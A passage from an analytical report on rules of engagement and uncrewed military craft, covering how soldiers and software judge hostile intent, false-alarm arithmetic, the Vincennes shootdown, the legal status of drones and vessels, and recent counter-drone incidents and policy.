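Gaston gave the soldiers the same scenarios, including a man digging beside a road who might be planting a bomb and a man on a telephone who might be reporting a convoy's position. American soldiers were the most willing to fire in both cases, if other evidence pointed to a threat. French soldiers generally said they would not fire, or would fire only on a specific order.

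German soldiers who had served before Germany relaxed its ROE in the summer of 2009 said they had to wait until someone fired at them. A commander who served before and after the change said that afterwards "you could also base it on the intent of the man". Engineers who want to train software to recognise hostile intent cannot just collect scenes and ask soldiers to label them, because two soldiers from the same army could give opposite answers about the same scene and both could be following their orders.

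The study also contains many mistakes:

- US Marines in Helmand shot a man who was crossing a river with a yellow jerry can, because bomb-makers used such cans.
- A platoon commander took four women's sickles for weapons, and his unit killed the women with an anti-tank missile. They had been gathering grass.
- British troops called in a helicopter strike on a man they thought was planting a bomb. He was carrying watermelons home from the bazaar.

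A better camera might have saved the women and perhaps the man with the watermelons. It would not have saved the man at the river, because the soldiers correctly identified his jerry can but were wrong about why he had it.

Local knowledge helped soldiers judge hostile intent. Early in the Iraq war, soldiers in some areas routinely shot people digging near roads at night. They later learned that farmers worked at night to avoid the heat. One American military lawyer guessed that perhaps a third of soldiers would once have considered a night-time digger hostile, and that by 2012 nobody did. A classifier trained on the early judgements would have learned the soldiers' mistake, and would have scored well in testing if the testers had used more such judgements as their answer key.

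Fear and fatigue also mattered. Interviewees said that troops saw more threats after losing comrades, and that soldiers close to going home took fewer risks with their own lives. American tours lasted 12 to 18 months, compared with four to six months for many European forces. Several French and German soldiers thought their own armies might have behaved more aggressively if their tours had been as long.

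Some commanders also claimed self-defence to get permission for actions that were not defensive. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander in Kunduz, ordered an airstrike on two hijacked fuel tankers that had become stuck in mud. He declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy. A senior commander told Gaston that this was the only way to get the strike approved under the restrictions then in force. The strike killed an estimated 100 to 150 people, mostly civilians collecting fuel. Software that accepted "troops in contact" as an input would have been working from false information, however well it reasoned.

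Gaston's evidence is mostly anecdotal and cannot be used to estimate an error rate. It is also hard to tell from interviews whether a bad shooting resulted from a broad rule or from a soldier ignoring the rule. But a US Defense Department study that Gaston cites found that mistaken perceptions of hostile intent were a leading cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

### Corn's criticism of the American rules

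Gary Corn thinks the standing rules apply the wrong body of law to small units. He had worked on a draft revision of the rules and was the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command when he published his criticism. The rules developed from a 1981 set of peacetime rules for naval forces, which was meant to protect aircraft carrier groups from a Soviet first strike. Such a strike would have been an attack on the United States, so the drafters borrowed their concepts from the law on force between states. Later editions extended those concepts to individual soldiers.

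The definitions also became broader. In 1981 hostile intent meant a threat of imminent force by a foreign force against the United States or its forces. The 1986 edition added terrorist groups and the protection of citizens, and the 2000 edition added threats to the mission. The sentence separating "imminent" from "immediate" was added in 2005. Corn traces it to the Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy, which claimed a right to act against threats whose time and place were uncertain. Corn sees no legal basis for giving a sentry the same latitude, whatever the merits of that policy for a government facing terrorists.

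One of Corn's examples is the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, in which Marines operated under self-defence rules. Their ROE treated anyone carrying arms openly in the area as committing a hostile act or showing hostile intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary. This let the Marines attack a whole class of people on sight while calling it self-defence. Corn accepts that the law of armed conflict would have justified most such attacks anyway, but he worries that soldiers will carry this broad view of self-defence into quieter places. When the 82nd Airborne Division went to Haiti for earthquake relief in 2010, some of its soldiers arrived with an overly aggressive view of self-defence from Afghanistan.

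Corn's alternative comes from human rights law. He would permit deadly force only as a last resort, "when strictly necessary" against a violent act, or an imminent threat of one, that was likely to kill or gravely injure someone. Hindering the mission would no longer justify deadly force. This is close to the law-enforcement standard and would be easier to defend in court than the present text. It would also give the officer ashore no authority to kill the fast boat's crew merely to save an uncrewed boat.

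Corn's argument is weaker at sea, as he partly concedes. He says it is reasonable to assume that an attack on a navy ship is an attack on the nation. The older concepts may therefore fit at sea, though it is less obvious that they fit a small uncrewed boat.

Two other American military lawyers, John Cherry and Michael Rizzotti, suggest in the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) that the terms "hostile act" and "hostile intent" may be useful outside armed conflict but cause confusion within it. If a car speeds at a checkpoint in wartime, they would have soldiers ask whether the driver is taking a direct part in hostilities. Direct participation can justify force for longer than self-defence does. They fear that soldiers trained only on self-defence will hesitate when the law would let them shoot.

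### What a sensor measures and what needs interpretation

An observer infers intent from several cues at once. Sensors can measure part of each cue, but those measurements are often not enough to determine whether the intent is hostile.

| Cue | What equipment can measure | What remains to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Position, course and how close the craft will pass | Whether it is heading for the patrol boat or for a harbour behind it |
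| Speed | Speed and acceleration | Whether the crew is attacking, racing bad weather or showing off |
| Identification signals | Whether a transponder is on, and its code | Whether the code is honest, and why a silent craft is silent |
| Response to warnings | A radio reply or a change of course | Whether the crew heard, understood and could comply |
| Equipment and posture | Shapes, heat and radar emissions | Whether a long tube is a fishing rod or a launcher, and whether anyone means to use it |
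| Context | Timetables, weather and records of past incidents | How much these should count today |

Warnings are unusual because they create new evidence of intent. The American lawyers' *Rules of Engagement* describes how soldiers at a checkpoint use signs, loudspeakers, barriers and dazzling lasers partly to find out what a driver intends. A driver who slows down has probably seen the warning and has no wish to attack. One who keeps going may be a bomber, but a US commander told Gaston that soldiers had once fired on a speeding car taking a pregnant woman to hospital.

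The handbook says that this method is much harder to use on patrols and convoys because soldiers cannot arrange the surroundings in advance. The patrol boat has the same difficulty, but it could move aside and check whether the fast boat turned to follow. Moving aside would threaten nobody, and a turn to follow would be better evidence of hostile intent than the fast boat's original course.

Governments can also avoid having to judge intent by basing a rule on something easier to observe. ExecutiveGov reports that US guidance for military installations treats unauthorised drone flights as a surveillance threat even before they cross the perimeter. A sensor operator can check for an unauthorised flight without guessing at the pilot's motives. But a surveillance threat is not necessarily a threat of imminent force, so such a rule alone cannot justify endangering people.

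### How software infers intent

The simplest programs give each track a threat score. An engineer assigns points for factors such as closing speed, distance and a missing transponder signal, and the program adds them up. An officer can see why a fast boat scored 80, but the point values are the engineer's guesses, and a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of attack.

A Bayesian network gives a probability for each possible explanation of a vessel's behaviour, such as attack, smuggling or fishing. The designer lists the explanations and estimates how often each would produce each cue. The program then updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. If a fast boat turns away after a hail, for example, the probability of attack falls. The results are only as good as the estimates, and navies have few peacetime attacks by explosive boats to base them on.

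Neural networks can learn to classify intent from sequences of positions, speeds and headings that engineers have given labels such as "attack", "reconnaissance" or "transit". Researchers often test these networks on simulated engagements, in which they assign the intent themselves, and accuracies above 90% are common. The network may therefore be learning how the simulator's designers think attackers behave, and a real attacker can deliberately avoid that behaviour, for example by pretending to fish.

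Anomaly detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, so they need no examples of attacks. This suits peacetime because harmless traffic is plentiful, but a flag only means that a track is unusual, and the vessel could be a fishing boat with a broken rudder. Language models could add context from radio transcripts, port notices and intelligence reports, but they could also produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer.

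Overall accuracy is a poor measure of any of these methods. If one track in 10,000 is hostile, a program that labels every track harmless is 99.99% accurate but misses every attack. For the waters where it will use the system, a navy needs to know both the share of hostile tracks the system catches and the share of harmless tracks it flags as hostile.

### Why peacetime produces so many false alarms

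Even good accuracy figures can be misleading if attacks are rare. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical classifier that catches 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, applied to a million tracks in a peaceful strait and a million in a war zone.

| Assumed numbers | Peace: 1 track in 10,000 hostile | War: 1 track in 10 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 100 | 100,000 |
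| Hostile tracks flagged | 99 | 99,000 |
| Harmless tracks flagged | 9,999 | 9,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1% | About 92% |

Both columns use the same classifier. If *p* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *c* the share of hostile tracks the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless tracks it flags, the chance that an alarm is real is *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, nearly all the alarms come from harmless traffic.

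An officer in the peaceful strait would see about a hundred false alarms for every real one. If the patrol boat fired at each alarm, almost everyone it hit would be harmless. The classifier would still be useful for lookout, because it would reduce a million tracks to about 10,000 worth a closer look and miss only one attacker. To make half the alarms real without any other evidence, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

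The same arithmetic may help explain Corn's worry about Haiti. Soldiers who had learned to read threats in Afghanistan brought their expectations to Haiti, where attacks were much rarer, so the same suspicious movement was much less likely to mean an attack.

Independent evidence helps a lot. Suppose a camera system has the same error rates as the classifier, but its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If the officer considers only the tracks that both systems flag, about 98 hostile and 100 harmless tracks remain, so about half the alarms are real. If a third such system also had to flag each track, about 97 hostile tracks and one harmless one would remain.

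Real systems are seldom so independent. Two programs that use the same radar feed will share its faults, and two cameras will both struggle in fog. Ramos (2026) describes a similar problem among people in *We Shot the Wrong People*. Ray Ramos was leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to indicate where the enemy was. He authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. If the people making the reports shared an expectation about where the enemy was, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

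Warnings help separate hostile boats from harmless ones because more of the harmless ones turn away. The classifier flagged 99 hostile and 9,999 harmless tracks, so about 1% of the flagged boats are hostile. If a radio hail turns away 80% of the harmless boats but only 5% of the hostile ones, about 94 hostile and 2,000 harmless boats keep coming. Only about 4.5% of the boats that ignore the hail are hostile, but the hail has cleared some 8,000 harmless boats. If a flare then turns away 95% of the remaining harmless boats and 10% of the remaining hostile ones, about 85 hostile and 100 harmless boats are left, so about 46% are hostile.

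That is still close to 50 percent, and the law does not set a probability at which the officer may fire. These numbers might also overstate what the second warning adds, because a skipper who has collapsed at the wheel will ignore both. Warnings also take time, so early detection is valuable even when the detector cannot determine whether a track is hostile.

### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

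On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iran Air Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. American warships were in the Gulf to protect shipping during the Iran-Iraq War, in which the United States was not formally taking part. The captain fired in self-defence at what he took for an attacking fighter, though lawyers can argue about whether that morning's clashes amounted to an armed conflict.

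He had reason to fear waiting too long. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship in the Gulf, USS *Stark*, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Corn notes that investigators judged the ROE at the time sufficient for the *Stark* to defend itself without being hit first.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). According to its chronology, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, another American warship saw seven Iranian gunboats speeding towards a Pakistani merchant ship. The *Vincennes* sent a helicopter to watch them, and opened fire on the boats after their crews turned their guns on it. Flight 655 took off a few minutes later. While some of the crew in the cruiser's command centre fought the gunboats,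 others tried to identify the aircraft.

The recorded data showed an ordinary departure. The aircraft climbed steadily on a nearly constant heading and kept transmitting a Mode III transponder code, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. Civil aircraft use Mode III, but military aircraft can use it too, so the code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. Fogarty found that the aircraft was at 10,000 feet and climbing, flying at 400 to 475 miles an hour within its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had at first told the public that it was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside the corridor.

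People in the command centre reported a Mode II signal, which only military aircraft use, on a code they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The recordings show no such signal from the airliner. One plausible explanation is that an operator's equipment was still interrogating the area around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military shared, and received a reply from an aircraft on the ground. In that case, the signal was real but the crew attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

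The reports of a descent are harder to excuse, because the altitude readings were rising. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that blamed sailors for misreading the radar data under pressure and passing faulty information to the captain, Will Rogers. The inquiry used the term "scenario fulfillment" for crew members unconsciously fitting the evidence to the attack they expected. Yet the crew of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* had tracked the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile shortly before the *Vincennes* fired.

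The *Vincennes* had also sent radio warnings, which the airliner did not answer. Some went out on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor. The pilots may have heard others on the civil distress frequency without realising that the "unidentified aircraft" was theirs. The airliner's silence was therefore weak evidence of hostility, and the ship's crew gave it too much weight.

Defending Rogers in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to establish that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. By the end, then, Rogers was looking for proof that the aircraft was harmless, although the definition of hostile intent requires evidence of a threat. In an area with daily passenger flights, an unidentified aircraft was much more likely to be an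 airliner than an attacker. A government that programmed the patrol boat to treat unresolved tracks as hostile would build the same mistake into every encounter.

### Whether machines would do better than frightened people

People who think machines could make these judgements more safely can cite the *Vincennes*. Its radar worked, and a simple program comparing successive altitude readings would not have mistaken a climb for a dive out of fear. Gaston's interviews suggest that fear, grief and exhaustion affect many decisions on land too. Software has none of these, and it can apply the same threshold on the last day of a deployment as on the first.

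But a program could also have shot down the airliner. If it had attached the Mode II reply to the wrong track, even correct calculations would have started from a false input. If its designers had programmed it to expect Iranian air support during a gunboat battle, it might have given that expectation too much weight, as the crew did. The most helpful addition would have been a display or alarm to alert the captain that the reported descent contradicted the radar.

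Ramos reaches a similar conclusion from his own mistake. He thinks a system that fused sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009, but he opposes letting a machine make the lethal decision in close ground combat. He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less clutter. Objects are easier to detect and track there, but their intent may still be hard to judge. Flight 655 was misjudged even though it was a large aircraft in a marked corridor under working radar.

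Ramos also argues that AI computes rather than judges, and that more data will not change this. As a prediction about performance, this is hasty, because a system does not need to understand an angler as another person would to predict reliably that the boat will turn away. His objection is stronger as a claim about who should be responsible for a killing, and lower error rates would not address it.

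Because the patrol boat has no crew to protect, it can hold fire for longer, as a sentry gun can, which allows more time to observe the other craft. The *Vincennes* had several hundred people aboard, so its captain could not accept a missile hit in order to be certain. A remotely operated boat would have the same advantage as an autonomous one.

Machines also have weaknesses that a frightened crew does not. A fault in shared software could recur across a fleet, whereas one captain's misjudgement affects one ship. Opponents could also study the software's thresholds by approaching a patrol boat repeatedly, since a boat following a fixed rule might respond the same way every time. Gaston's interviewees described similar tactics by Taliban fighters, who fired at foreign troops and then dropped their weapons, knowing that many of those troops could not shoot an unarmed man.

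A fair test would give crews and software the same encounters and measure missed attacks and false alarms separately. The encounters would have to include places and tactics that the software's designers had not seen, with hostile tracks as rare as in peacetime. The test should also include crews advised by the software, since software that outperforms unaided crews might still do worse than the two together.

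Navies could measure false alarms by running the software silently on ordinary patrols, with no connection to a weapon. By a standard statistical rule, if the software raised no false alarms on 30,000 independent harmless tracks, navies could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. A busy strait could supply that many tracks in months, but probably few or no attacks, so these trials could not show how many attacks the software would miss.

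Exercises could fill part of that gap if the mock attackers were free to pose as anglers, switch off their transponders and learn from each attempt. The human crew's performance, needed for the comparison, would be harder to test realistically because a crew in an exercise knows that the missiles are not real.

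## Whether an uncrewed system may defend itself, and when it may be shot down

Suppose the officer ashore is right that the fast boat is attacking. Crews usually fire in self-defence to save their own lives, but the patrol boat has no crew. The officer needs another reason to fire, and some reasons are much easier to justify in law than others.

### What there is to defend when nobody is aboard

The strongest reason is danger to other people. If a ferry is passing behind the patrol boat, an explosion could kill its passengers, and the officer may protect them just as the captain of a crewed warship could. Losing the patrol boat could also endanger people later, because whoever captures it gets its gun. America's domestic Standing Rules for the Use of Force allow deadly force as a last resort to stop the theft or sabotage of "inherently dangerous property" such as weapons and explosives. The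 risk of capture is a much weaker reason if the gun locks itself and nobody can fire it without a code.

The patrol boat is property. If nobody is in danger, the law-enforcement standard allows the coastal state to use reasonable force to keep it, but not to kill for it. This limit protects the people in the fast boat, so it would not apply if the officer knew that the fast boat had nobody aboard.

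ROE often give some property extra protection by designating it mission-essential. Lucianna Stamper, a US Navy lawyer writing in the Naval Law Review (2021), notes that even in wartime, ROE generally allow deadly force to protect property only if it is essential to the mission or a commander has specified it, perhaps because it contains secret systems. The patrol boat might qualify if it carried the only sensor monitoring the strait for mines. The American definition of a hostile act leads to a similar result because it includes force used to impede the mission. But a court applying human rights law would still ask whether the shot protected anyone's life.

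A government vessel on non-commercial service also has sovereign immunity, so other states may not arrest, board or search it. Immunity makes a seizure unlawful but does not by itself permit anyone to shoot the people responsible. The owner can protest, demand the vessel back, claim compensation or take countermeasures. Countermeasures are acts short of force that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in response to another state's breach.

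### Ship, warship or equipment

Governments disagree about whether an uncrewed craft is a ship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not define "ship", but it defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces with external marks of nationality, a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, found it unclear whether uncrewed craft are ships and unlikely that they can be warships, but thought states could still use them lawfully.

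In *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Nasu and Letts (2020) trace the definition of a warship to a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships. They find no sign that its drafters meant to exclude uncrewed vessels, which were not technically possible at the time. In their view, customary law will stay unsettled until state practice becomes widespread and almost uniform.

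The 2017 edition of the US Navy's *Commander's Handbook* called uncrewed surface and underwater vehicles "sovereign immune craft". Under the 2022 edition, they can also be warships if a commissioned officer commands them and a crew under military discipline operates them "by remote or other means". The Chief of Naval Operations decides which ones to designate as warships, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022). An article from CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security, supports this reading by arguing that "manning" is part of a state's duty to keep its ships safe and need not mean having people aboard.

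Mark Valencia, a scholar at a Chinese research institute, objects in *US-Iran sea drone dispute highlights vast scope for conflict over unmanned vessels* that declaring a drone a warship "does not necessarily make it so", and doubts that the American sail drones Iran seized in 2022 had sovereign immunity. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, by the Chinese research group SCSPI, calls the handbook an American attempt to make international law unilaterally. Valencia and SCSPI have a point, since a manual for one navy cannot bind the others. But *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, by Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), found that the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand all treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels in at least some situations. Britain registered 23 of them in 2021 alone. Fletcher and colleagues still think there is too little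 agreement to establish a rule of customary law.

The dispute over whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship matters most in war, when only warships may exercise belligerent rights such as enforcing a blockade. Nasu and Letts conclude that without warship status, an autonomous craft could use destructive force only in self-defence, unless a warship launched it and kept sufficient control over it. In peacetime, the patrol boat's right to defend itself depends much less on that status. The boat belongs to the coastal state either way, and a government may defend its property or protect a ferry without a warship.

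Classifying the patrol boat as a ship also imposes duties. Under the international collision regulations, every vessel must keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", and the law of the sea requires ships' masters to help people in distress. Fletcher and colleagues think a remote operator with cameras and microphones might satisfy the lookout rule, but would have to meet the same standard as a sailor on the bridge. A U.S. Naval Institute article argues that remotely piloted vessels do not comply with the regulations and that foreign adversaries exploit this to seize them. But the flag state is primarily responsible for a badly run vessel, and poor seamanship does not give another navy a general right to seize it.

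### Four incidents

Four encounters show how governments have applied these ideas. The United States owned the uncrewed craft in all four.

| Incident | Response | American legal position | Other side's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016: a Chinese navy crew seized an underwater drone in the South China Sea | Washington protested, and China returned the drone within days | The drone was a sovereign-immune vessel in international waters | China was protecting other ships and their crews, and objected to US military surveys |
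| June 2019: Iran shot down a Global Hawk surveillance aircraft near the Strait of Hormuz | President Trump called off planned strikes, and the US reportedly carried out a cyber operation | The aircraft was in international airspace; in January 2020 the US called the shooting an "armed attack" | The aircraft had entered Iranian airspace |
| August and September 2022: Iranian forces towed one sail drone in the Gulf and held two in the Red Sea | US warships went to the scene and got all three back | They were US vessels exercising freedom of navigation | The drones endangered shipping, and the first had drifted into a busy lane |
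| March 2023: a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea | US operators brought the drone down in the sea, and Washington protested and released video | The interception was unsafe and unprofessional, and took place in international airspace | There was no contact; the drone had its transponder off in airspace Russia had restricted for its war in Ukraine |

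The US government did not publicly respond to any of these incidents with immediate armed force. It could recover the small craft through diplomacy or by sending a ship. In 2022 the Iranians released the first sail drone four hours after a US warship and helicopter approached, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). They kept the other two for 18 hours. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Seizures Raise Questions About Unmanned Maritime Operations* reports that those two came back without their cameras and satellite equipment.

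It is unclear how much the United States lost, because USIP describes the first sail drone's equipment as sensitive, while the Washington Institute reports that the US Navy considered the technology commercial and not sensitive. If the Navy was right, the sail drones would have been hard to call mission-essential. The Washington Institute also considers Iran's account of a drifting drone highly improbable, because these craft navigate themselves and one had sailed around Antarctica.

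The Global Hawk was far more valuable, at about $176 million. An Iranian commander said his forces also had a crewed American patrol aircraft in range, with 35 people aboard, and chose not to shoot it down. If so, Iran also distinguished between destroying a machine and killing its enemy's personnel.

### Whether destroying a drone is an armed attack

Before 2019, states had rarely had to decide whether the destruction of an uncrewed machine could justify force in response. Stamper draws on a Harvard collection of letters in which states reported self-defence to the UN Security Council between 1945 and 2018. States often cited destroyed property in these letters, but always together with a breach of their territory or a danger to life.

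Stamper argues that destroying a military drone is clearly a use of force, because the drone represents its state as a crewed warship does. On the American view, any unlawful use of force is enough to trigger Article 51, but states that follow the *Nicaragua* judgment would first ask how grave the attack was. Agnes Callamard, then the UN's rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called the American description of the Global Hawk's loss as an armed attack "questionable". *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law*, from Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, also rejects the idea that every unlawful use of force is an armed attack. It points out that hostile forces have never before been able to weaken a military this much without risking a single casualty.

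Stamper would use the requirement of necessity to resolve much of the disagreement. The more a state depends on a craft, the easier it is to justify force to protect it, and repeated losses can strengthen the case. For a single cheap sensor, diplomacy will usually be enough. If only an uncrewed craft is at risk, she would not allow force against an attack that is merely expected, but she would allow an "on-the-spot" defence against an immediate threat. The patrol boat could therefore shoot down a missile heading towards it, after a warning if time allowed.

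This is a sensible compromise between states, but it would not justify killing a sailor in the fast boat who threatens nobody.

Stamper also explains that the legal test of proportionality compares a response with the force needed to stop the continuing threat. A common mistake is to compare it with the loss already suffered, as Trump did when he said that the deaths expected from the planned strikes on Iran would not be proportionate to shooting down a drone. Under the legal test, the loss of an uncrewed aircraft could sometimes justify a response that kills people. But if the threat ended when the drone fell, a strike days later would look like retaliation.

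### Whether to let it fire on people who board it

Suppose the fast boat slows and comes alongside, and two people throw a towline over the patrol boat's bow. A government could write ROE that let the patrol boat fire on them after a warning, even though they have not attacked anyone.

The best argument for using force to protect uncrewed craft is that leaving them undefended encourages others to seize them. Stamper quotes a remark that uncrewed systems make tempting targets because they "have no mothers". A navy with a hundred sail drones cannot escort each one. Capture can also be worse than destruction, because the captors can study the sensors and codes. The two people are also free to leave once the patrol boat has warned them.

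But the people approaching may be trying to help rather than steal the boat. A silent boat with nobody visible on deck looks like it is in trouble, and the duty to help people in distress encourages passing sailors to come closer. A tug skipper might tow it away in good faith, for the reason Iran gave. If the patrol boat shot someone, it could not pull them out of the water or treat the wound. The argument about deterrence is also too broad, since a state could use it to justify booby-trapping a weather buoy.

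Permission to kill boarders is therefore very hard to justify unless they are about to gain control of something that endangers lives. A government can usually prevent that by disabling the dangerous thing instead of killing the boarders. The patrol boat also has several other options, which the officer could combine.

An uncrewed vessel can run away. If it heads directly away at 25 knots, a fast boat pursuing at 35 knots gains on it at only 10 knots and takes 12 minutes to close the two nautical miles, instead of less than three and a half. An underwater drone might dive. A sail drone is usually too slow to escape.

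The patrol boat could also play a loudspeaker message in several languages, telling the two people whose boat it is, that nobody aboard needs rescue, and that cameras are recording them. An honest rescuer would probably then leave. Stamper recommends that ships launching uncrewed craft film the operation when they can, because there may be no witnesses to who took the craft or where it was.

If they stay, the patrol boat can make itself less valuable to them by locking its gun and erasing its encryption keys and stored data. After the 2023 collision, General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, said the military had taken steps to ensure nothing of value remained on the MQ-9. A false alarm can do harm here too, because a boat that erases everything may be unable to steer. It would be better to erase the secrets first and keep the lights, position signal and engine working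 until a crewed ship arrives.

Stronger measures short of gunfire need more care. A dazzling light could blind the helmsman of a fast-moving boat, and a vessel that sinks itself could drown someone who has boarded it. The Pentagon's Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office, which works on weapons for use between verbal warnings and gunfire, cited recent seizures as evidence of "an ambiguous legal environment" in an article republished by DSIAC (2023), a US defence information centre. But better equipment cannot settle whether a person towing an uncrewed vessel is stealing it or rescuing it.

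### Why an uncrewed intruder has less protection

The same reasoning makes it easier to justify shooting down somebody else's drone. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that by doing so the state would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects. It added that human dignity would not prevent the state from shooting down an aircraft that was empty or carried only the attackers. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a similar law in 2008.

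Aviation law treats civil and military aircraft differently. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, killing 269 people, states amended the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, to bar the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The amendment does not protect military drones, but it may protect civil ones, since it makes no exception for aircraft without pilots. The convention also prohibits pilotless aircraft from flying over another state's territory without special permission.

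Whether a coastal state may shoot down a drone depends heavily on where the drone is. A foreign military drone that flies over the state's fuel depot without permission violates its airspace, where foreign aircraft have no general right of innocent passage. Over the high seas, the state can't claim such a violation and would need a separate justification, such as self-defence. This is why the United States and Iran argued about the Global Hawk's position.

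An uncrewed boat in a state's territorial sea gets more protection than a drone in its airspace, because foreign ships, unlike aircraft, have a right of innocent passage there. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, expects states to exploit unclear and inconsistent maritime law by using uncrewed boats to harass rivals with few legal consequences. Baker also warns that a state doing this may misjudge what its rival is willing to do in response.

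ROE for the depot could therefore allow guards to fire on a drone when they could not fire on a light aircraft. The guards would have less need to judge a pilot's intent, but they would have to be sure that no pilot was aboard. Sensors may be better at detecting whether an aircraft has a cockpit than at showing what its pilot intends. Speed is a poor guide, though, because a long-range attack drone flies about as fast as a light aircraft. If software wrongly labels a crewed aircraft as uncrewed, the guards lose their main reason for holding fire.

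### Poland and the new European rules

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, around 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s took off, and allied forces shot down at least three of the drones. Many of the drones were unarmed decoys. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which covers threats to a member's security, and did not invoke the collective-defence clause in Article 5.

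The worst publicly known damage to a building was at a house in the village of Wyryki. A Polish newspaper reported that a missile from one of Poland's own F-16s had hit the roof after its guidance failed. Tomasz Siemoniak, the minister responsible for the security services, said this was probably true. Nobody was hurt. Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed Russia for sending the drones, but a government that fires over a village still has to take precautions to protect the people living there.

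When a drone is shot down, the drone or its debris falls to the ground. If a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour loses power at 1,000 metres and falls freely, it lands about 14 seconds later and roughly 700 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. The defenders may therefore need to fire well before the drone reaches a town, or wait until it has passed. Jamming the drone avoids the need for a missile, but the drone may still crash, and interference with satellite navigation can affect airliners.

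Romanian pilots faced this choice three days later, when they followed a Russian drone for about 50 minutes. A new Romanian law had given the armed forces power to destroy drones in peacetime, and the pilots had authority to shoot this one down. According to the defence ministry, they held fire because of the risk to people and property below.

Other governments also loosened their rules or proposed to. Two weeks after the Polish incursion, Lithuania's parliament voted to make it easier for the army to shoot down drones that violated the country's airspace. In October 2025 Britain's defence secretary announced plans to let forces guarding military bases shoot down unidentified drones. The German government proposed giving the armed forces a wider role in stopping dangerous drones, which had been mainly a job for the police. These changes mostly concern who may fire and how much danger they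 must show first, and do not make it easier to identify what is in the air.

### American counter-drone guidance and two mistakes in Texas

Two incidents near the Mexican border in February 2026 showed how defenders can pick the wrong target. In the first, US border officers near El Paso used a counter-drone laser borrowed from the military. According to news reports citing officials, their target turned out to be a party balloon. The Federal Aviation Administration ordered the airspace over the city closed for ten days but reopened it within hours.

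About two weeks later, near Fort Hancock, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone that it considered threatening. Members of Congress said the drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, the agency that had used the laser near El Paso. No one was aboard, so only the drone was lost, but the mistake showed that two parts of the same government, working along the same border, could fail to recognise each other's aircraft.

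Hegseth later tried to speed up counter-drone work. In a memorandum dated 28 September 2026, which the Pentagon released on 2 October, he told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone requests as operational risks. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the memorandum ordered a review of how units get permission to use radio frequencies. Hegseth also sought to cut the time for approving tested software from months to days or weeks. A joint task force, JIATF-401, would keep shared hazard assessments and technical data for safety reviews.

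A corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, mainly changed how legal reviews reach the Pentagon's top lawyers. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

The changes Vincent describes affect approvals and give no one new authority to shoot. Some delays are only paperwork, and removing them could get better sensors to a base sooner. But an official who refuses a request because friendly aircraft use the same airspace must now report the refusal as a risk. Unless the task force records mistaken engagements just as carefully, officials will have more reason to worry about refusing a request than about another border agency drone being hit.

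## Deciding in advance: speed, delegated authority and changing rules

Quicker approvals for counter-drone equipment do not help once a threat is on its way. When there is no time to ask for permission, someone has to decide in advance what a system may do, without knowing what it will meet. Militaries have made such decisions for decades about guns that shoot down missiles, but these decisions are much harder to justify when a boat with people aboard is approaching.

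### When there is no time for a person to decide

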